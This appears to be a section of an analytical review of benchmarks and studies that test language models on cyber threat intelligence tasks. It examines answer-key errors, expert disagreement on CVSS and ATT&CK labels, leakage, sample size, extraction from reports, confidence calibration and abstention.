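AthenaBench's countermeasure scenarios, like its technique scenarios, come from ATT&CK's technique descriptions. The right answers are the mitigations that ATT&CK links to the technique. In one example, an attacker uses Windows Task Scheduler to run a malicious program at 3 a.m. ATT&CK links four mitigations to this technique: managing user accounts, managing privileged accounts, configuring the operating system, and auditing.

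The published prompt requires the model to return exactly four mitigation numbers. That suits the scheduler example but not a scenario with fewer than four correct mitigations. If only one mitigation is correct and the model includes it among its four, precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so the F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.40. This is the highest possible score in that scenario for an answer that follows the instruction.

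| Right mitigations in the answer key | Highest possible F1 with four answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 did not always follow the instruction to return four mitigations. In one scenario, an attacker connects a small device to a workstation to control its keyboard and mouse remotely. GPT-5 returned only network segmentation, while the answer key has "limit hardware installation". GPT-5 would have scored 1.00 for returning only the correct answer, but 0.40 for including it among four mitigations. The prompt itself is inconsistent, because its example of a correctly formatted answer contains two numbers.

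GPT-5's F1 of 32.6 therefore can't be read as about a third of a perfect performance. If every scenario had one right mitigation and GPT-5 always returned four, the highest possible F1 would be 40, and 32.6 would be close to it. If every scenario had four right mitigations, the highest possible F1 would be 100, and 32.6 would be poor. The actual maximum depends on how many mitigations each scenario has and how many each model returned, and the published averages include neither.

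ATT&CK had 44 mitigations for company networks in January 2026. Guessing four of them at random would give an average F1 of about 4 out of 100 when one mitigation is correct and about 9 when four are. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.6 and Qwen3 4B scored 4.8, so these models knew almost nothing about which mitigations ATT&CK links to which techniques. GPT-5 clearly knew some of these links.

The score also measures agreement with ATT&CK rather than the quality of the advice. GPT-5 answered that isolating unauthorised devices would stop anyone from reaching the device in the scenario over the network. This answer received no credit, although a security team might reasonably isolate such devices as well as restrict new hardware.

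### Training small models on the catalogues

A model that lacks these facts can learn them. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on 32,000 examples from ATT&CK, NVD and other security sources. The basic method is reinforcement learning. The model answers each question eight times, and a program checks each answer against the catalogue and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

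This works badly for facts that the model hardly ever gets right. If its chance of a right answer is 1%, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time, and when none earns a reward, training has no better answer to reinforce. So when none of the eight answers is fully right, the researchers show the model the right answer and have it write a short explanation. They filter out explanations that are poor or reveal that the model had seen the answer, then train the model to give the remaining ones in response to the original question. They skip this step for severity questions, because a nearly correct vector already earns a partial reward.

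| AthenaBench task | Llama 3.1 8B | With ordinary reinforcement learning | With the added step | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 67.6% | 71.9% | 73.9% | 92.0% |
| Weakness type | 48.4% | 66.3% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| Severity | 76.0% | 82.6% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Technique | 17.4% | 32.0% | 48.4% | 76.0% |
| Countermeasures, F1 × 100 | 6.7 | 30.9 | 42.1 | 32.6 |

The trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-5's published scores on severity and countermeasures and came close on weakness types. The comparison is approximate because the GPT-5 scores come from a different study, AthenaBench, where the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.8% on weakness types instead of 48.4%. But the trained model's lead of nearly ten points on countermeasures is probably too large to be explained by such differences between studies.

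For weakness types and severity, the model trained on CVEs from before 2025 and was tested on CVEs from 2025, so it must have become better at classifying vulnerabilities it had not seen. For countermeasures, the training and test scenarios are worded differently, but the answers come from the same links between techniques and mitigations, so the gain may come mostly from memorising those links. This is useful to an analyst, but the model will need retraining when MITRE changes the links.

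The results also varied between the four models. Qwen3 4B's countermeasure score fell from 6.5 to 5.1 after the full training, and on severity it did better with ordinary reinforcement learning (88.1%) than with the added step (80.0%). The researchers did not repeat the training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. They also used 900 questions from these five tests, out of 8,000, to help decide which version of each model to keep, which may have raised the scores slightly.

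Security training does not always help this much. Foundation-Sec and Llama-Primus-Merged, two security models that other developers built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 15.4 and 7.8 on countermeasures and did worse on severity than the original Llama. In the AthenaBench study, Llama-Primus-Merged scored 17% on attribution, compared with 24% for the original. The Minerva training set includes 779 attribution examples, but Alam and colleagues left AthenaBench's attribution task out of their final evaluation.

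## How far the answer keys can be trusted

Every score so far assumes that the answer key is right. If the key lists the wrong weakness type for a vulnerability, a model that names the right one loses a point. Suppose a model is right on a share p of the questions and the key on a share q. If their mistakes are unrelated and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key, then

score = p × q

GPT-5 scored 71.6% on AthenaBench's questions about weakness types. If, hypothetically, one label in ten were wrong, its true accuracy would be 0.716 ÷ 0.9, or about 80%. Wrong labels can also inflate a score, because a model that learned from the same catalogue may repeat the catalogue's mistakes and be marked correct.

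Nobody knows q, but agreement among experts gives some idea of it. If two experts answer a question differently, at most one can match the key.

### Severity scores that people do not reproduce

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users, who had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it, to score four vulnerabilities each. The researchers then compared some of the users' choices with the guidance from FIRST, which publishes CVSS.

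| Vulnerability | Property | Choice that fits the guidance | People who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, malicious download | Attack vector | Network | about 70% |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Attack vector | Local | about 60% |
| Cross-site scripting through a link | User interaction | Required | 76% |
| Cross-site scripting stored on a website | User interaction | Required | 58% |
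| Cross-site scripting stored on a website | Scope | Changed | about 40% |
| SQL injection (commands slipped into a database query) | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% |

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs when anyone opens the page. People disagree about whether opening the page counts as user interaction, but in FIRST's examples it does.

Ratings of scope were worse. About 60% of people chose "unchanged" for all five vulnerabilities on which the researchers compared scope ratings, whether or not that was right. Finn's coefficient was below 0.1 for each vulnerability, on a scale where 0 means the ratings vary as much as random ones and 1 means everybody agrees.

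Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating (such as low, medium or high). In total, 51 of the 118 ratings changed, or 43%. Half of the ratings were for missing safeguards, such as a server that reveals its software version, and some participants doubted that CVSS applies to those. But ratings for the two ordinary vulnerabilities changed about as often, in 25 of 59 cases.

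Wunder and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of people's ratings under version 2 of the standard differed from NVD's.

The newer figures probably exaggerate everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues picked properties that experienced users had called troublesome, and because more than half of the participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. Still, inexperience doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since years of experience with CVSS made no difference, while knowing the documentation did. About 30% of participants had never read the documentation, and 57% thought that the availability property covers data, which the standard excludes.

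A language model may well know the manual better than many of the participants, but that doesn't guarantee a high score. NVD supplies the answer key, and some participants complained that NVD doesn't follow the guidance strictly.

How large is this disagreement next to a model's errors? Take a stored cross-site scripting flaw that anyone on the network can exploit easily and without an account, with limited harm to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. The two disputed properties give four possible scores:

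| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No user interaction | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The answer is 6.1 under FIRST's guidance. If people chose the two properties independently, in the proportions that Wunder and colleagues found, their answers would be off by 0.5 points on average. GPT-5's average error on AthenaBench was 1.12 points over all eight properties. So the kind of disagreement seen among professionals could account for a good part of the model's error, at least on flaws like this one.

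### Where the official answer comes from

An NVD entry can contain two severity scores, one from NIST and one from the organisation that submitted the CVE, which may be the software's vendor. Alam and colleagues used NIST's score for AthenaBench where both existed. A model that gave the submitter's score would therefore be wrong by the answer key whenever NIST's score differed.

For weakness types, the benchmark includes only entries with exactly one CWE number. This makes marking simple, but it probably removes many of the entries for which NIST and the vendor chose different types. Analysts have to deal with those entries too, and the benchmark's 71–72% doesn't cover them. Counting such conflicts in NVD would show how much the rule matters.

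In April 2026, NIST began prioritising for analysis vulnerabilities in critical software and those that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited by attackers, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. For the remaining entries, analysts may have only the data from the submitting organisations, and eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* reports that this data varies in quality and depth. The same article says that NIST accepts requests to analyse particular CVEs.

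The change affects tests as well as analysts. AthenaBench can draw new questions from NVD automatically, and the vulnerabilities in its published edition date from January to July 2025, before the change. A new edition would have to rely more on the submitters' labels or use mostly flaws that have been exploited or that affect critical software. Either way, its scores would not be comparable with those of 2025. If much-discussed flaws are easier for models, as the research on rare facts suggests, using mostly exploited flaws and flaws in critical software would also inflate their scores.

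This problem also affects the older tests. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that NIST had been struggling to keep its entries complete for more than two years, and acknowledged it in early 2024. CTIBench used only vulnerabilities from 2024 that had a CWE type, so its sample leaves out any that nobody had labelled yet.

### Attack techniques that overlap

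ATT&CK labels are harder to settle than CVSS scores, because two techniques can describe the same action. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 works on extracting techniques automatically, gives an example from the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. T1112 is "Modify Registry", and T1547.001 covers changes to particular registry keys that make a program start when a user logs on. If a sentence mentions only a registry change, a reader can't tell which technique applies. Büchel and colleagues think that a human expert couldn't tell many such pairs apart from a single sentence. They name these ambiguities and the shortage of good labelled data as the main obstacles to progress, ahead of any weakness in the models.

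In one AthenaBench question, an attacker disables a server's protection software and changes registry values to stop event logging. The answer key accepts only T1562, Impair Defenses, which is the better answer because it covers everything the attacker did. A model that answers T1112, Modify Registry, gets no credit, even though that technique accurately describes part of the scenario.

Three studies measured how far people agree on such labels. For *AnnoCTR* (2024), a collection of labelled threat reports, a security professional with five years' experience labelled nine reports that the project's main annotator had already done. Their technique labels matched with an average F1 of 0.54. The second annotator had no time for proper training in the scheme, so *AnnoCTR* treats this score as a rough estimate, probably too low.

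The other two use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of items and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 0.67. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports the same value for two researchers who judged 147 technique labels in 25 reports, though it used a weighted version of kappa, which penalises near misses less. Their task was easier than an analyst's, because they only had to say whether an existing label fitted.

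In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), annotators labelled sentences from 83 incident reports, choosing from 211 techniques. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, averaged 0.68 over 114 techniques, and 49 of these fell below the study's quality threshold of 0.7.

Security companies also disagree about how to label threats. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three vendors' detection products, which shared no technique label for 51% of the threats they had in common. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since two products can detect different actions by the same malware.

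| Task | Agreement between people | A model's score against a key |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 57% of ratings unchanged after nine months | Average error of 1.12 points (GPT-5, AthenaBench) |
| All techniques in a text | F1 of 0.54 (*AnnoCTR*) | F1 of 0.64 (GPT-4 Turbo, CTIBench) |
| Techniques in a sentence | Average kappa of 0.68 | Macro-F1 of 0.35 (GPT-5.2, Meng and colleagues) |

CTIBench took its descriptions from ATT&CK's own malware pages, which already sort the behaviour by technique, while the people in *AnnoCTR* worked from whole reports by security companies. The second row therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo labels reports better than a professional.

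The third row is more informative because its average kappa of 0.68 can be roughly compared with a macro-F1 score. When a technique appears in only a few of the sentences, kappa is close to the F1 that one annotator would get if the other's labels were the key. GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 of about half that on sentences labelled by experts. The annotators and GPT-5.2 were tested on different collections of sentences, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that GPT-5.2 made many errors that ambiguity doesn't explain.

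Testing a tool on labels from the same source it was trained on can hide inconsistencies between sources. Meng and colleagues trained an existing tool, TTPXHunter, on ATT&CK's example sentences. It labelled 95.2% of other ATT&CK examples correctly, but only 44.7% of the expert-labelled sentences. They attribute the gap to inconsistent labels, which is plausible, but the expert-labelled sentences are also three times as long, which may also have lowered the score.

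A language model then wrote notes on how to tell overlapping techniques apart. With these notes, the open model Qwen3-32B improved from 0.11 to 0.39 on the expert-labelled sentences, so at least some of the boundaries must be learnable. But the notes also supplied technique numbers and definitions that Qwen may not have known, so clearer boundaries may not explain the whole gain.

### Questions that models wrote

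The knowledge questions have a different weakness, because a language model wrote most of them along with their answers. GPT-5 wrote 3,879 questions for AthenaBench. GPT-5 and Gemini Pro then answered them all, and people reviewed only the ones that at least one model got wrong. The reviewers removed 279 questions as ambiguous or impossible to answer from the text, and corrected 126 more, some only for wording or format. In total, they removed or corrected 10% of the questions GPT-5 wrote.

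The real share of faulty questions could be higher. If GPT-5 misread a source and wrote a wrong answer, it would probably choose the same answer when tested, so only Gemini's answer could expose the error. Gemini might make the same mistake, since the error correlations in CTIBench showed that large models often do. Checking a random sample of the questions that both models passed would give an estimate of how many faults were missed.

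The procedure also affects models unequally. An ambiguous question that GPT-5 got wrong went to a reviewer, who could remove it, while one that only Llama got wrong stayed in and lowered Llama's score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the two highest scores on this task. They may well be the most accurate, but some of their lead could come from this filter.

For CTIBench, people checked about 3,000 questions, whether or not a model had missed them. Alam and colleagues mainly found questions with several right options and questions with a wrong answer in the key. Even this fuller check seems to have missed some faulty questions. One published question, which all five models got wrong, asks which of four tools can use PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language, to discover email accounts. The key gives Magic Hound, which is a threat actor (also known as APT35) rather than a tool. Another option,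 MailSniper, is a PowerShell tool for searching company email, so there is a good case for choosing it.

That is one of the 293 questions that every model missed. It doesn't show how many of the others are faulty, but it does mean that not all 293 should count as gaps in the models' knowledge.

Alam and colleagues concede that GPT-5 has a modest advantage because it wrote test material, and this advantage extends to the technique and countermeasure scenarios. They cite research on models that recognise and favour their own writing when they grade text, but no model grades the answers here, so that finding applies only loosely. GPT-5 more likely benefits from having built the wrong options, or chosen which details to keep in a scenario, according to its own understanding of the subject. The scores give little sign of a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 0.2 points higher than GPT-5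 on techniques, where GPT-5 wrote every scenario. Comparing scores on a second set written by Gemini from the same sources would show how large the effect is.

### Questions that models may have seen

Test questions leak when they, or the pages they come from, end up in a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. This is hardly a flaw for plain questions of fact, which are meant to test recall. It matters for attribution questions, which are meant to test whether a model can identify an attacker by reasoning from the evidence in a report about a new attack. A model trained on the original report, including the attacker's name, can answer just by recognising the text.

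One remedy is to compare questions from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. If memory of the test material helps, scores should fall after it. Alam and colleagues did this for two CTIBench tasks:

| Model | Techniques, F1 before | Techniques, F1 after | Attribution before | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 | 0.62 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 50% | 43% |
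| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 35% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.49 | 0.43 | 58% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 25% | 29% |

The differences are mostly small for techniques, and Gemini 1.5 did better on the newer material. Alam and colleagues conclude that the scores are a fair guide to how models will do on future reports.

For attribution, they conclude that memorisation helps to some extent, since every model except Llama 3 8B did better on the older reports. For Gemini 1.5, this is true only if plausible answers are counted along with correct ones, because its share of correct answers was higher on reports from after the cutoff.

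The apparently large drop for GPT-4 Turbo is from 18 of 31 reports before the cutoff to 8 of 19 after it. With so few reports, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −12 to +44 points, so the table is compatible with either a strong effect of memory or none. Newer reports may also be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage, for example because a group has changed its tools.

The weakness-type task showed no sign of leakage. CTIBench's vulnerabilities date from 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. As a check, Alam and colleagues repeated the task with vulnerabilities from 2021. Leakage would have raised scores on these older vulnerabilities, but four of the five models did slightly worse on them.

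This kind of comparison stops working as models are replaced, because all of CTIBench predates the cutoff of a model trained in 2026. AthenaBench addresses this by drawing questions from a chosen date range, but it dates ATT&CK techniques by when MITRE created or last modified the entry. An old technique therefore counts as recent if MITRE has recently edited its page. Questions about vulnerabilities are less prone to this error because each vulnerability has its own publication date. But new vulnerabilities now often lack a NIST label, so test writers may have to choose between new questions and official answers.

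Withholding part of a test is another remedy. Alam and colleagues published between 10% and 50% of each AthenaBench task and withheld the rest. They drew several random selections and published the one on which models' overall results were closest to their results on the full test. GPT-5 scored 65.6% on the public part and 66.1% on the full test. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the withheld ones, the public questions were probably in its training data.

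### How many questions are enough

Even with a perfect key and no leakage, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. For a score p on n questions, the usual approximation for the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-5 attributed 39 of AthenaBench's 100 reports correctly. The standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 100), or 0.049, so the margin is 9.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 49%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 30% to 49%. GPT-4o's 35% is well inside both ranges.

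Both models answered the same questions, so a sharper comparison counts only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Even then, the evidence that GPT-5 is better is weak. It would be strongest if GPT-5 got four questions right that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o got none right that GPT-5 missed. But if the two models were equally good, four such questions would all favour the same model one time in eight. Any other pattern with the same lead would be weaker evidence still.

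Luck can change scores on the attribution task considerably. GPT-5 got 15 of the 50 published reports right (30%). Its total was 39 out of 100, so it must have got 24 of the other 50 right (48%). With chance differences this large, a leak would have to raise the score on the public half a lot before anyone could detect it in this task.

The other AthenaBench tasks are large enough for firmer comparisons:

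| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,000 | 92.0% | 91–93% |
| Weakness type | 2,000 | 71.6% | 70–74% |
| Technique | 500 | 76.0% | 72–80% |
| Attribution | 100 | 39.0% | 30–49% |

These intervals account only for chance in which questions were sampled. Adding questions narrows them but doesn't correct errors in the answer key. For weakness types, the margin is about 2 points either way, while one wrong label in ten would make GPT-5's measured accuracy about 8 points too low, so better labels would improve that task more than additional questions. For attribution, the shortage of questions is the bigger problem. If the two models' results are treated as independent, a four-point gap, such as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, would exceed its margin of error only with about 1,100 reports or more. GPT-5's 24-point gain from web search exceeds its margin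 of about 13 points even with 100 reports.

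## Extracting facts from full reports, and whether confidence reveals errors

An analyst reading a threat report often wants to know who attacked, when, how, and through which vulnerabilities. The model doesn't have to remember these facts, because they are in the text. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024, extract such facts from reports.

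They used 350 public reports about campaigns by 86 threat actors between 2008 and 2020. The reports average 3,009 words, and the longest has 21,569. From each report, the model had to extract the threat actor, the campaign's start date, the CVEs the attackers exploited, and the attack vector, which is how they got in (such as a link in a targeted email). The prompt set out the steps, fixed the output format and listed the permitted attack vectors. The answer key was a hand-curated dataset that Massacci built earlier with two other researchers.

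| Without examples or extra training | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor right | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| Campaign right (actor and start date) | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| CVEs, recall | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| CVEs, precision | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| Attack vectors, recall | 75% | 74% | 83% |
| Attack vectors, precision | 53% | 68% | 67% |

For every 100 CVEs in the answer key, GPT-4o found 87 and added about 43 that were not in it. Campaign scores are 12 to 15 points below the scores for the actor alone because a campaign counts as correct only if its start date is also correct.

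### Why short texts gave better results

Earlier studies had reported a precision of 83% to 89% for this kind of extraction, but their inputs were only 18 to 106 words long, shorter than the 174-word abstract of the paper by Mezzi and colleagues. A single sentence usually contains one threat actor and perhaps one vulnerability, so there is little to confuse. A full report also covers the group's earlier campaigns, other groups that used the same method, and vulnerabilities that played no part in the attack. One report on the group APT37 mentions both a link in a targeted email and an unknown attack vector, and the model has to determine which one applies to the campaign.

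This explanation is plausible, but the paper hardly tests it. It shows only one example in which a model extracts everything correctly from a paragraph but makes mistakes on the whole report. The earlier studies used different texts, models and kinds of facts, so length is not the only difference. Precision for threat actors on the full reports was 87% to 89%, as high as in the best of the short-text studies. A direct test would compare a model's scores on the relevant paragraph of each of the 350 reports with its scores on the whole reports.

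*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) provides better evidence by testing newer models on the same collection of reports. Qian estimated where the candidate answers came from for two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. About 66% were names or identifiers that the report mentions only as background, and another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. Two other language models classified most of the answers, so these percentages are approximate, but fabrication is a minor problem when the model is given the report.

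Qian counted every identifier a model returned, so its precision scores of 3% to 34%, far below those of 2024, don't mean that models have become worse at reading. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, returned about 15 CVEs per report when the answer key had at most two. When Qian changed the prompt to ask for the main actor only, the average F1 for threat actors rose by 0.11 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for GLM, but the same change barely changed the scores for CVEs.

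### Examples and extra training

Mezzi and colleagues tried to improve the results by putting worked examples in the prompt and, separately, by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on 70% of the reports. They tested both methods on the other 30%, about 105 reports. The examples raised the F1 score for CVEs in all three models, from 0.76 to 0.82 for GPT-4o, but lowered the scores for threat actors. With so few reports, a score of 0.82 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so chance could explain most of these changes.

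The paper concludes that neither method seems to help, but fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87, the largest F1 gain for facts extracted from reports. It also cut Gemini's share of correct campaigns from 77% to 61%.

The other fine-tuning results are hard to trust. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 have identical scores for all nine kinds of fact in the study, with all 27 figures matching to two decimal places. Two models from different companies are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set may be a copying error.

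Five of the nine kinds of fact come from a second task, in which the models had to complete a threat actor's profile from memory, given only the actor's name and a short description. They named the right country for 70% to 78% of the actors, but their F1 for the CVEs each actor had exploited was only 0.08 to 0.19. This fits the earlier finding that models struggle with arbitrary identifiers.

Gemini and Mistral also scored 2% on identifying the type of actor. There were only three types (criminal, nation-state actor and spy), so random guessing should have scored about a third. The models probably used labels that the answer key didn't accept, though Mezzi and colleagues interpret the scores as an almost complete lack of knowledge. After seeing worked examples, Gemini scored 54%.

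### Measuring confidence

If a model's confidence showed where its errors were, a team could accept the confident answers and check the rest. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

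ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 65 are right. All the answers fall in one confidence group, so the ECE is |0.65 − 0.90|, or 0.25.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, each right answer contributes 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong answer contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The Brier score is (65 × 0.01 + 35 × 0.81) ÷ 100, or 0.29.

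If the same model lowered its confidence to 65% on every answer, its ECE would fall to zero. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors because it would be the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier score would fall only to 0.23. A score of zero requires full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one.

### What happened to GPT-4o's calibration

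Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because token probabilities were not available for the other two models. They calculated GPT-4o's confidence in each fact by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer. This makes long answers look less certain. For example, an answer of ten tokens at 99% each gets a confidence of about 90%.

| ECE of GPT-4o | Untuned | With examples | Fine-tuned |
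|---|---|---|---|
| From the report: threat actor | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| From the report: campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| From the report: CVEs | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| From the report: attack vectors | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| From memory: country | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| From memory: CVEs | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| From memory: attack vectors | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning worsened calibration for most facts but improved it for CVEs in reports. The largest change was for CVEs recalled from memory, where the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.15 to 0.91. The fine-tuned model's precision and recall on these were both 0.00. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so the model would have been about 91% confident in these answers on average.

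A likely reason is that the training answers were all specific and complete. The model could learn from them to produce a definite list of CVEs, but it could not learn which CVEs belonged to threat actors outside the training set.

The exact figures call for caution because they don't fit the Brier score of 0.98 for the same CVEs. If all the answers were wrong, the Brier score would be the average of the squared confidences, which can't exceed the average confidence of 0.91. The two measures must therefore cover different answers or depart from the usual formulas. The direction of the change is more credible than its size, and the result comes from one 2024 model.

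### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Most users never see token probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is. In Qian's tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) of this stated confidence was between 0.53 and 0.94. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol did no better than the two cheap models, which typically stated a confidence of 80% to 90% or more, though only 5% to 32% of their answers matched the answer key.

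Some of that gap comes from the marking. A CVE that the report mentions as background is marked wrong, but if a model interpreted the question as whether the CVE appears in the report, its high confidence would be reasonable. A separate problem, which doesn't depend on the marking, is that nearly all the stated confidence scores were between 80 and 100, so they barely distinguished good answers from bad ones.

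Agreement between repeated answers worked better. Qian had the models extract the facts five times, with some randomness, and used the share of attempts that included an item as the confidence in that item. For CVEs, this reduced the ECE to between 0.16 and 0.21. DeepSeek's threat-actor answers were right 32% of the time overall, but the 30% with the highest agreement were right half the time.

Agreement still can't show whether the report is true. Qian added a false sentence to each of 45 reports, linking a CVE to the attack, and the two cheap models accepted the link in 95.6% and 100% of cases, usually with high confidence. A human reader with no other source might well do the same. More worryingly, DeepSeek linked a fake CVE to the attack in 26.7% of cases when the inserted sentence said the CVE was unrelated, compared with 4.5% for GLM.

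Language models are overconfident outside security too. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If that pattern holds for security facts, a confidence threshold chosen using famous vulnerabilities will let through too many errors on obscure ones.

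### Averages that hide changing answers

Two analysts who ask the same question may also get different answers. To measure this, Mezzi and colleagues ran the tests with examples and the tests of fine-tuned models ten times, and calculated an interval for each average score. They used the same seed and set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. For extraction, the intervals were at most 0.02 wide according to the paper's text, but its results include one of 0.03. For facts recalled from memory, the widest was 0.06.

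Mezzi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are inconsistent, but 0.02 is smaller than most differences between the models in their own tests. The interval is also a poor measure of consistency because it describes the average, so it would shrink with more runs even if the answers varied just as much.

An average can also stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 reports right in each of two runs. It could fail on the same 25 reports both times or on 25 different ones, in which case 50 answers changed between right and wrong. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed, so its narrow intervals are compatible with either case.

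Later work shows that this does happen. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested tools that screen add-ons for AI agents, running each tool three times. The F1 scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.02 in 23 of 28 settings, but two of the tools changed their verdicts on many individual add-ons.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) repeated an identical vulnerability scan ten times with GPT-5 mini. Of 8,115 places in the code that might contain a flaw, 93.1% received the same verdict every time. The changes were concentrated in the small group of suspected flaws, which are what a security team cares about. The published figures imply that a single run reported only about 55% of the places that at least one of the ten runs reported. Of the findings that rested on several judgements within a run, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those that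 rested on one.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) used four Claude models to check code generated from 26 prompts for security flaws. The most consistent pairing of model and checking procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 with one of the two procedures, gave the same verdict in all ten runs for only 11 of the 26 prompts.

Models answer ordinary questions more consistently. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 users' questions to five models ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently and Claude 4.7 92.2%, measured by whether the answers implied one another. Some answers still contradicted each other. In one, Claude wrote that HTTPS, the protocol for secure web pages, guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain. In another, it wrote that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality, so a test that averaged the scores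 would have missed the contradiction.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) also found little variation when agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet investigated incidents repeatedly. However, it measured performance by category of task, which can hide changes in individual answers.

Some tasks allow a way around the problem. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026), the model writes a short program to search the logs instead of reading them itself. An analyst can inspect and save the program, which gives the same result on the same log every time, although a new request might produce a different program.

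### Questions that a model should decline

The simplest way for a model to signal a likely error is to abstain. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 466 true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities published in 2024, after the training cutoffs of all seven models tested. One statement is that exploiting CVE-2024-0017 requires action by a user. In one version of the test, the model judged the statement using the CVE record. In the other, it received only the statement and was supposed to answer "X", meaning it didn't know.

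| Model | With the record: right | Without the record: declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 8.4% |

GPT-3.5 gave a verdict on about 427 of the 466 vulnerabilities that it could not have known. How well a model reads a record poorly predicts how often it abstains. Llama 3 70B read the records almost as well as GPT-4 but declined to answer less than a third as often, and less often than the much smaller Llama 3 model. When models answered without the record, they mostly agreed with the statement.

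A high score here is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that always answered "X" would score 100%. The identifiers also contain the year 2024, so a model can decline by comparing that year with its training cutoff. That comparison doesn't help with an obscure CVE from 2018, which the model may remember vaguely and incorrectly. A harder test would mix old, obscure vulnerabilities with well-known ones and penalise both wrong answers and needless abstentions.

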